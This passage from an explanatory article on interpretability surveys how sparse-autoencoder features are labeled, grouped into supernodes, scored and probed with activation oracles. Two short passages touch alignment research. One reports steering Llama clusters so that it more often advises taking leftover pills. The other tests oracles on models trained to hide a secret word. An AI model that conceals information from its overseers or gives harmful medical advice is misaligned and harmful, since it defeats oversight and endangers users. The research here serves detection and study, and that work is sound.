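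This calculation would work just as well with codes, but interpreting the grids takes some arithmetic. If codes replaced the numbers, a program could still record all 10,000 strengths. However, it would have no numerical order for the rows and columns, so the diagonal lines would disappear. Some regularities would remain, such as those for a feature that responds to sums ending in 5, where the 100 rows form ten sets of ten identical rows, one set for each last digit. A system with knowledge of mathematics but not of people could probably make sense of that pattern.

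Even so, a few of these features reflect human habits. Some promote numbers that start with 95, a property that depends on how people write numbers. Another promotes "simple" numbers, meaning small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. Knowing how to add wouldn't explain why 360 is included, which is probably because people divide a circle into 360 degrees.

Few behaviors can be checked this exhaustively. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ three-token sequences. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be much less accurate for behaviors like refusals, where a model may have dozens of slightly different features and there is no grid to check them against.

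### Reading a feature from its weights

A description can also do without examples altogether. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare a feature's encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ and decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ with the model's own token vectors:

$$\mathbf{r}_i = W_E\,\mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{p}_i = W_U^\top\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds the list of numbers the model starts with for each token. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ produces the logits, and $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the normalization just before $W_U$. Both $\mathbf{r}_i$ and $\mathbf{p}_i$ have one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores in $\mathbf{r}_i$ estimate how strongly each token would activate the feature, and those in $\mathbf{p}_i$ estimate how much the feature would raise each token's logit.

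For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the tokens with the highest output scores include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". If codes replaced the words, nobody could tell that the feature is about cold. A program could still detect that the model gives these tokens similar embeddings and that the feature raises the scores of a few tokens far more than those of the rest.

Liu and Deng use both of these facts to decide whether a feature's top tokens belong together. They measure the cosine similarity of the top ten tokens' embeddings, and the entropy of the top 100 scores, which is low when a few tokens dominate. They also use Levenshtein similarity, which is high when a few single-character edits turn one token into another. This helps identify features like one whose top tokens are mostly variants of "ex". Levenshtein similarity, like the first-letter tests described earlier,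 depends on the tokens' spelling but not their meaning.

A feature has to pass all three tests. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Averaged over layers, about 24% of features pass in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. Because the cutoffs are medians, half the features in the layer used to set them fail each test by design, so at most half could pass all three there. The pass rates therefore don't mean that three quarters of the features lack a meaning.

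The differences between layers depend less on the cutoffs. When Liu and Deng varied the cutoffs between the 40th and 60th percentiles, the ranking of the layers changed little (rank correlation of at least about 0.88). In both Gemma models, the output scores are most coherent in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers have coherent output scores, while more than half do in the final layer. The input scores show the opposite pattern and are rarely coherent after the first third of the model.

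This is probably because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, whereas Llama 3.1 uses separate ones. Describing Llama's features only by the tokens they promote would miss what most of the early ones do.

A language model that judged the token lists agreed closely with the tests, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Liu and Deng also ablated features that passed the tests and compared each with a feature that had failed but wrote an equally large vector at the same token. Ablating the feature that passed changed the logit of its top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for features that passed, depending on the layer and model, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for those that failed. A large gap was likely, since Liu and Deng measured the effect on a token they had already identified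 from the weights.

Some features may mainly affect attention, and a list of tokens won't describe these well. Liu and Deng multiply each such feature's decoder vector by the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads. This shows how the feature changes what a token attends to and how much attention it receives. They report that features are most involved in attention in the middle layers.

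Weights can also suggest effects that never occur. For a cross-layer transcoder, the weight of the direct route from feature $s$ to feature $t$ through the residual stream is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot \mathbf{e}_t$$

Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest such weights for a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of the connected features had no obvious relation to games. Some pairs of features are never active on the same text, so the connection between them does nothing, however large its weight. They call this interference and correct for it with

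$$V'_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two features' strengths and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large sample of text. If the features are never active together, the result is zero. Suppose instead that $V_{st}$ is 0.4, that $t$ always has the same strength when active, and that $s$ has a strength of 3 in half of those cases and 0 in the rest. The average strength of $s$ is then 1.5, and the corrected weight is 0.6.

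After this correction, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. The correction needs activations from real text, but nobody has to read the text. Its main weakness is that it misses suppression. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the formula gives their connection a weight of zero.

### Merging features into supernodes

A graph is still hard to follow when its features are described one at a time, so researchers merge features into supernodes, usually by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that fully annotating a single graph can take a researcher one to two hours.

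In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues merged three features for "digital" because only the initial D mattered. The three features also have positive edges to the same later features. A program could merge them based on those shared edges, without knowing what the word means or how it begins.

Shared edges aren't always enough to group features. Ameisen and colleagues merged features that were active in similar contexts, promoted similar tokens, or had similar edges, depending on the claim they were making. They tried clustering by decoder vectors and by connections in the graph, but no automated method covered all the groups they needed.

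For example, the supernode for Michael Jordan contains features for "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities, and a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Someone who sorted features by their labels would have put the "synergy" feature in a different group. The supernode works well for explaining how the model arrives at "basketball", but it would obscure how the model distinguishes Jordan from other celebrities.

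Once someone has chosen the groups, the edges between them are a matter of arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from group $S$ to group $T$ as

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

where $A'_{ts}$ is the share of feature $t$'s input that comes from feature $s$, and $f_t$ is the share that comes from outside $t$'s own group. Suppose $T$ has two features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, 0.6 of it from $S$. The second gets half its input from the first and 0.2 from $S$. The edge is $(1 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2)/1.5$, or about 0.47. The second feature counts for less because it partly repeats the first.

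### Clustering by causes and effects

ADAG, the system from Arora and colleagues, forms the groups automatically. In their main experiments, it works on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. On each prompt, it gives every neuron in the circuit an attribution profile with two parts:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Contrib}_j = m\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial m}$$

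Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$, and $z_j$ is the logit of a likely next token $j$. The first part shows which input tokens activated the neuron. The second shows which outputs the neuron raises or lowers. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the logit of "Austin", the neuron contributes 0.6 to that logit.

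Researchers more often look at the text just before a neuron activates. Arora and colleagues found that in Llama, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain neurons only in the first three layers. Profiles also cover influences from further back and effects on later tokens.

Two neurons belong together if both parts of their profiles are similar. For each prompt $c$, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of the input parts and of the output parts, replaces negative values with zero, and calls the results $a_c$ and $b_c$. The overall similarity of neurons $i$ and $j$ is the average harmonic mean over the set $C_{ij}$ of prompts where both are in the circuit:

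$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,a_c\,b_c}{a_c + b_c}$$

If $a_c$ is 0.9 and $b_c$ is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas an ordinary mean would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions score 0.

ADAG then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. It computes

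$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron a position in a space with fewer dimensions, and a standard algorithm, k-means, divides the neurons into clusters by position. Arora and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand. They used 64 for questions about state capitals, 20 for a set of prompts about medical advice, and 256 for addition.

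They tested the clusters with the silhouette score, which compares a neuron's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1. They also measured how much the clusters varied in size, and how often two neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects on the outputs. With 64 clusters, some of the results were:

| Similarity measure and clustering method | Silhouette | Variation in size | Opposite pairs |
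|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, as above | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Harmonic mean, without normalizing $L$ | 0.20 | 3.05 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, without normalizing $L$ | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |

A silhouette of 0.19 is modest. A neuron with that score is only 19% closer to its own cluster than to the next one. With 16 clusters, the score fell to 0.07. The boundaries between clusters are therefore rather arbitrary. Arora and colleagues didn't choose the version with the best silhouette because its clusters were very uneven.

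The causal tests are more encouraging. On the question about Dallas, zeroing the "Dallas Texas" cluster had a large effect, as described earlier. Zeroing a cluster that promotes the names of capitals changed the answer to "Texas", which had a probability of 93.4%. Zeroing a cluster that suppresses southern capitals raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. Most of the other clusters made little difference on their own.

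On addition, the clusters were easy to recognize but had less effect. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums and examined 18 + 24. One cluster was active when the sum was close to 40 or 140, and another when it was even. Zeroing or doubling any single cluster never changed the top answer from 42, but there were small effects in a sensible direction. For example, zeroing a cluster for even sums put 41 and 43 among the five most likely answers, at 2.8% and 1.5%. Since addition in these models uses several parallel paths, changing one cluster may not be enough to change the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the clusters could be used to predict the effect of removing several at once.

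The medical prompts show that the clusters can be useful beyond textbook examples. In one, a user complains about "ridiculous" advice and mentions five leftover pills, and Llama sometimes recommends taking them all. Without intervention, 28% of 50 responses gave harmful advice. Doubling a cluster triggered by "ridiculous" raised the share to 90%. Zeroing a cluster triggered by "pills" raised it from 28% to 88%, although 21% of those responses were incoherent. The program formed these clusters from profiles alone, but a language model had to judge which responses were harmful.

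ADAG also describes each cluster in words. Arora and colleagues compared its descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had selected. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict the group's real profile, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For inputs, ADAG's descriptions scored 0.77 and the expert's 0.78. For outputs, ADAG's scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. The procedure may explain part of ADAG's lead on outputs, since the researchers kept the best of 20 machine descriptions, and the model that wrote the output descriptions also scored them.

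### Grouping features by their labels

Patel and colleagues take the opposite approach and group features by the meaning of their labels. For each transcoder feature in a graph from Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini writes a label from five text examples and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then proposes supernodes based on the prompt, Gemma's three most likely next tokens, and the labels of the 50 most influential features. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, then merges equivalent supernodes and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

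Two tests compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In the first, a language model saw a description of a supernode and ten feature labels, and had to pick the one that belonged to a member of the supernode. In the second, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate a member of the supernode.

| Grouping | Correct label | Correct texts | Features grouped | Supernodes |
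|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Top 150 features | 82.8% | 84.2% | 68.1 | 7.5 |
| Top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| All features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| All features, without the final revision | 92.3% | 82.1% | 250.1 | 11.1 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
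| Chance | 10% | 50% | – | – |

The test on labels favors the automated method, which used labels to form its groups. People may merge features with different labels because the features have the same function, as with "synergy" and Michael Jordan, and this lowers their score. On the test that used texts, people and the automated method did about equally well. Both tests measure whether a group has a recognizable theme, not whether its members work together in the model.

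In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues tested how supernodes affect the model's answers. They wrote 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying a state before naming its capital. Their method produced a supernode for that step in 97 of them. In two of the others, it missed features for the step that were present, and in the last, the pruned graph contained no such features. Zeroing the supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, so on these questions grouping by theme found parts the model uses.

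The method failed on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers already knew about, even though the grids describe arithmetic features completely. Words are adequate for a concept like "Texas", but "numbers" or "sums" doesn't distinguish a lookup feature from one for the final answer. The method also ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and the edges of the graph, information that might have helped it separate the two.

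Patel and colleagues then annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was, using handwritten criteria. The researchers reviewed the ten highest-rated graphs and found two worth reporting. In one, the prompt describes a highway that follows "the North", and the model continues with "Fork". Features for rivers are active although the prompt never mentions water. The model may have been planning ahead, since it goes on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", but the researchers didn't test this. They also don't report how many interesting graphs the ratings missed.

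### Testing features on purpose-written prompts

Researchers usually label a feature using text that happens to activate it. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) instead uses new prompts written for the purpose. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five variations on it, called probe prompts. For the question about Dallas, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin".

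The next step is to measure where each feature is most active on each probe. One feature looks like a detector for "is" on the original prompt. On the probes, it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital". It therefore seems to promote "capital", which was impossible to see from a single prompt.

The method summarizes these measurements in a short list of numbers and applies fixed rules in order:

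1. If a feature peaks on the same token in at least 80% of probes, and on no other token, it is a detector for that token.
2. If it peaks reliably on function words, such as "is" or "the", and is in layer 7 or later, it promotes a nearby content word.
3. If its activity is spread widely over the prompt, it represents a relationship.
4. Most of the remaining features represent a broader concept.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The name comes from a token, such as "Texas" for a feature that activates most strongly on that token, or "Say (Austin)" for one that promotes "Austin".

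For the question about Dallas, the automated method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83. A graph that people annotated had 21 features in five supernodes and a completeness of 0.70. The automated version would be expected to cover more of the graph because it used so many more features.

Swapping entities is a better test. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, then checked whether Gemma 2 2B gave the second state's capital. The table compares the labeled features with random features, matched to them in number and layer, and with influential features, matched to them in total influence on the graph.

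| Task | Labeled supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These figures count a swap as successful if any of several combinations of supernodes worked, after a search for a suitable strength. That makes the absolute rates higher than a fixed procedure would give, but the controls also had a search for strength and still did much worse. In three of the four tasks, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled ones did. Suppressing an answer is therefore weak evidence for a grouping, much weaker than redirecting the model to a particular new answer.

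The automated method also did about as well as people in the one comparison available. With Texas as the target, its supernodes changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the other 49 states, and the human supernodes did so for 38. In both cases, the automated method chose the features to suppress, because only the Dallas graph had human annotations.

### What remains when the words are gone

ADAG's clustering is a structural step. Given the same prompts and settings, it would form the same clusters if codes replaced every word. Its profiles contain only activations and gradients, and it compares neurons within each prompt, so nobody has to decide which words correspond across prompts. The names ADAG adds afterwards are less stable than the clusters. Arora and colleagues list one cluster as "western state capitals" in one place and "Montana capitals" in another.

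Patel and colleagues' method would have nothing to compare, because labels written about codes would contain no themes. Probe prompting is partly structural. Someone has to understand the original prompt to write the probes, and Birardi and Paulo supply a list of 87 English function words. They found that this approach doesn't carry over well to French. But once the probes and the list exist, a program could take both as codes, classify every feature and form the same supernodes, named after codes instead of words.

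Choosing how broad a group should be is harder without words. For the question about Dallas, Patel and colleagues tell their language model that it may merge features for neighboring southern states while keeping Texas separate. ADAG keeps separate clusters for many individual states and can't identify Oklahoma and Arkansas as states near Texas, but it can measure that zeroing either cluster leaves "Austin" at 96.5%. A program explaining this answer could therefore merge the two clusters because both barely matter, with little loss. For a question about what information the model has about the region, the same merge would be useless, and the program would need some other reason to keep them apart.

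The rivers in the highway sentence are a similar case. A program could detect that a group of features is active even though the tokens that usually activate it are absent from the prompt. This might help find candidates, but it would also pick up features that respond to a paraphrase or an unusual spelling. A person has to know that the sentence is about a road to see why rivers are surprising there.

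## How are features named, and how far can the names be trusted?

Language models now write most feature labels, because an SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to read examples of each. The labels describe the kind of text that activates a feature fairly well, but they are less reliable about how the feature affects the output. A good score for a label also doesn't show that the model learned anything worth naming.

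### From examples to a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 texts on which a neuron was active, and it wrote a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of other texts. They scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, a method called simulation scoring.

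Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the procedure cheap enough for whole SAEs. Their version has four steps:

1. Run the model and the SAE on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens that activate it, mark the active tokens, and list their strengths.
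3. Ask Llama 3.1 70B to describe what the marked tokens have in common.
4. Give the description to a language model together with other excerpts, and measure how well it can tell which ones activate the feature.

One feature was active on phrases such as "return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat". Llama labeled it as prepositions and verbs of movement or change that often indicate a return or reversal. Labeling a million features this way would cost about $200, excluding scoring.

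The first two steps are structural, but the choices made in them affect the label. A 32-token excerpt can't show that a feature depends on something a page earlier. Some features never get a label because the sample doesn't activate them. One SAE for Gemma 2 9B had about 131,000 features per layer, and 15% of them never activated when the model processed the text in 256-token pieces. With 1,024-token pieces, 5% never activated.

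A feature's label also depends on which excerpts the labeling model sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed Llama only the excerpts that activated a feature most strongly, the labels were concise and specific but did not cover weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths gave labels that covered more, but some were too broad to be informative.

### Cheaper scores

Simulation is expensive because the scoring model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this effort is unnecessary. SAE features are almost always off, so a label is useful mainly if it separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. They propose several scores based on this idea:

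- **Detection:** The scoring model reads an excerpt and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- **Fuzzing:** The scoring model sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and decides whether these are the tokens that activate the feature.
- **Embedding:** A small model turns the label and the excerpts into vectors and measures whether the label is closer to the excerpts that activate the feature.

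To check the scores, they had people rate on a four-point scale how well 81 labels fit about 700 excerpts.

| Score | Cost for 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

The costs for the first three assume that Llama 3.1 70B does the scoring. Fuzzing is cheaper than simulation and closer to human judgment, but it can give too high a score to a label that names the right token and ignores the context. Suppose a feature is active on "the" only in legal documents, and its label is just "the word 'the'". The label scores well on fuzzing because it helps the scoring model pick out the right tokens in legal excerpts, but it scores badly on detection because nearly all the non-legal excerpts also contain "the".

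### Precision and recall for one label

Precision is the share of the excerpts picked by the scoring model that really activate the feature. Recall is the share of the activating excerpts that it picks. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean. Suppose a feature responds to phrases about going back, and we test two possible labels on 100 excerpts that activate it and 100 that don't:

| Label | Picked, of the 100 that activate it | Picked, of the 100 others | Precision | Recall | F1 |
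|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs of movement | 90 | 30 | 75% | 90% | 0.82 |
| The word "return" | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 0.57 |

The label about movement is too broad and the one about "return" is too narrow. The broad one has the higher F1 score, but that depends on the test having equal numbers of excerpts in its two sets. According to Paulo and colleagues, fewer than 0.01% of contexts activate a typical SAE feature. At 0.01%, 100 of a million random excerpts would activate the feature. The broad label would match 90 of these and about 300,000 others, so its precision would fall from 75% to 0.03%. A label can score well on a balanced test and still be almost useless for predicting where the feature is active in ordinary text.

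A label that is too narrow often fits a feature's strongest examples perfectly. Its low recall shows up only on weaker examples, so a test that uses only the strongest ones misses it.

Labels vary widely in accuracy. Paulo and colleagues picked features that were active on a single sentence, without selecting for good labels. One label, for feminine pronouns and nouns that indicate a woman, scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, which began "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", scored 0.70 and 0.57. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either test.

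### Labels for what a feature does

All these scores test whether a label predicts when a feature is active, but researchers who want to steer a model need to know what changing the feature does. Huang, Geiger and colleagues found in 2023 that how well a label predicts a neuron's activations is a poor guide to how well it predicts the effect of intervening on that neuron. A feature might be active on every text about dogs while the model relies on something else to write about them.

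Some features are also much easier to describe by their effects than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its input-based label scored only 0.6 on detection. To describe its inputs, we would have to work out when the model is about to mention reputation, which may involve most of the computation up to that point.

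To score a label $z$ for a feature's effects, they change the feature while the model writes and compare the resulting text with ordinary output:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the change})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a scoring model gives to the label after reading the text. If the average log probability is −12 with the change and −15 without it, the score is 3, and the label is about 20 times as likely after the changed text. Scores can be compared fairly only between changes of equal strength, because a strong enough change could make any feature easy to describe by causing the model to repeat one word. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how far the change shifts the model's predictions.

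Features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on their effects, so a poor input-based label is weak evidence that a feature has no meaning. Two controls, features from an SAE with random weights and real features with shuffled labels, both scored lower.

Writing an effect-based label is still a semantic step, because someone has to read the new text to see that it is about reputation.

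### Replacing the person with a model

Automated interpretation does the routine work without a person, but it still depends on human concepts. Llama can label a feature "feminine pronouns" because it learned from human text what a pronoun is and which ones refer to women. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama's labels scored about as well as those written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, as we would expect if all three draw on similar knowledge.

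If we replaced the words with codes, Llama could still list the marked codes, and a scoring model could look for them in new excerpts. This would work for a feature that responds to a single token, but for the feature about going back, the list would miss every relevant word that wasn't in the 40 examples. A label such as "return or reversal" also covers "regress" and "backtrack", and it can be short because the scoring model has already learned what these words mean.

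A label's score depends partly on the scoring model. Paulo and colleagues got lower scores when they used a smaller scoring model on the same features and labels. A good score shows that one model's description was useful to another model, but the two may share errors if they were trained on similar text.

### Which example doesn't belong?

A feature can get a low score because it has no clear pattern or because its label is bad. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) evaluate features without using labels. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively tell which texts activate it, even if they can't put the pattern into words.

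In their test, a judge sees five excerpts of 32 tokens each and has to find the intruder. Four of the excerpts activate the feature at a similar strength, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. The active tokens are highlighted in the four, and about the same number of tokens are highlighted at random positions in the intruder. A judge who guesses at random succeeds 20% of the time.

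Paulo and Belrose themselves judged 56 features from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same test, and the rank correlation between its accuracy and theirs was 0.85. The correlation for fuzzing in the earlier study was 0.69, but the people and the model in that study did different tasks. Paulo and Belrose also invented the intruder test, so it would be good to repeat the comparison with other human judges.

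A variation of the test shows that how strongly a feature activates can carry meaning. All five excerpts activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of its activation strengths. If the feature only indicated whether something was present, the judge would have to guess and would be right 20% of the time. With four of the strongest examples and one of the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked the odd one 51% of the time. A label that describes only what the feature responds to would miss this difference. With four weak examples and one strong one, Llama was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing and hard to explain if strength were simply a matter of degree.

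The odd-one-out test separates recognizing a pattern from naming it, but it still needs a capable reader. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, was right only 27% of the time. Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the reader with vectors from a very small language model, measuring whether an excerpt was closer to others that activate the feature than to those that don't. These scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude's.

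If the words were replaced with codes, a reader could still find the intruder when the same code, such as K-4471, is highlighted in four excerpts and not in the fifth. The reader couldn't find it if the highlighted words were four different words for going back, because their codes would have nothing visible in common. Running the test with both words and codes would show how many features a reader can recognize by repetition alone.

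### Good labels on untrained models

Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on language models with random weights can also have features with high label scores. Such a model has learned nothing, so a high score alone does not show that a feature reflects something a model learned.

A more ordinary explanation is that even a random model gives every occurrence of "dog" the same starting vector, and its layers don't erase all trace of it. An SAE can use that trace to learn a feature that is active on "dog". The label "the word 'dog'" would then be correct and score highly, but it would describe a pattern in the input text rather than anything the model computes about dogs. The odd-one-out test should have the same weakness, because the repeated word would be easy to spot.

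So a label score can't show whether a feature reflects something the model learned. The comparison of random seeds by Gerasimov and colleagues, described earlier, was better at detecting an untrained model. Ablation can also help if researchers compare its effects with those in an untrained model.

### Finding out why a label failed

A low score could be caused by the SAE or by the model that wrote the label. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps people work out which is responsible. It shows a feature's examples next to labels from three language models, along with where the labels agree and how each label scores on detection, fuzzing and embedding.

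Three researchers with experience of SAEs used DECODE on all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each spent about two hours and judged 138 to 168 items by hand, some of them pairs of features. A classifier learned from these judgments and sorted the remaining features:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern in the examples | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
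| Labels missed a pattern in spelling or word form | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Labels missed the topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

Between 45% and 51% of the features were well explained. Nearly all of the rest had no coherent pattern that the experts could see, and Kim and colleagues attribute these failures to the SAE. If that is right, better prompts for the labeling model won't help much.

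The exact percentages are not very reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the tool's designers made a reference set of 233 features. Measured against it by F1 averaged over the five categories, the experts' complete results scored 0.37 to 0.41, only slightly above the 0.36 for an automatic method with fixed score cutoffs. The experts' judgments by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier may do better on ordinary features, since the reference set contains many ambiguous ones, but most of the numbers in the table come from the classifier.

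The experts identified 67% to 87% of the features that had no coherent pattern, while the automatic method identified 10% and called 58% of such features well explained. People are evidently still useful for recognizing when a fluent label doesn't describe a real pattern.

I would hesitate to blame the SAE for all of these features, though.

The experts read only the texts that activate a feature, so a feature like the one for reputation could look incoherent to them even if its effect on the output is simple. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such features may need their own category.

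One of the rarer failures can't be detected from a single label. Feature 13143 is active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and feature 13256 is active on "state". Each label looked accurate on its own, but one of the experts compared the two features and found that the first covers every word with that prefix except "state".

### Asking about activations directly

Some newer systems skip the separate label. A researcher gives a language model the activations of another model and asks a question about them in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of the model under study to do this. They put placeholder tokens in the copy's prompt and, after an early layer, add an activation $\mathbf{v}_i$ to the copy's own activation $\mathbf{h}_i$ at each placeholder:

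$$\mathbf{h}'_i = \mathbf{h}_i + \|\mathbf{h}_i\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $\mathbf{h}_i$, so activations from different layers have a similar size when they are added. The oracle is trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Only the last task needs no questions or labels, because the answers can be taken from any text.

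An oracle could answer questions by reconstructing the input text and reading it, so Karvonen and colleagues tested it on secrets that the text doesn't contain. They used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Another test used made-up biographies, and the prompt gave only a person's name. Oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, and untrained copies got about 5%.

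These are large improvements, but the oracle is still wrong four times out of five, so its answers need a measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that for free-text answers, agreement among 20 sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence. Counting matching answers doesn't require understanding them, but tuning the method used five secret words with known answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training in four ways to reduce problems such as vague and invented answers, but describe the gains in capability as marginal. An oracle's failure to mention a concept isn't good evidence that the concept is absent, because an activation can contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

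### Keeping the features in between

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) use an encoder to reduce a model's activations to 16 active features per token, chosen from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, a modified copy of the model, receives only those features. The researchers first train the two together to predict the next 16 tokens of web text. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user.

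The first stage compares token integers, so it would give the same features if codes replaced the words. The questions and labels come later, and the researchers get the labels from ordinary automated interpretation. The system therefore keeps structure separate from meaning, and someone who doubts an answer can look up the features behind it.

That check depends on accurate labels. In one example, hidden instructions implied that the user was a man, and the decoder had to say which gender the model assumed. The relevant features had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", though nobody in the conversation has either name. The features probably respond to something broader about men, and the labels describe only the examples that happened to be sampled.

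The objective also affects which features are useful. When Huang and colleagues used a fixed SAE as the encoder, the decoder's answers were poor. With the jointly trained encoder and enough training text, they were about as good as those of a system that reads the entire activation.

### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presented a further step, on the grounds that SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". The method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in detail, replaces the list of features with a paragraph of English. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training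 minimizes

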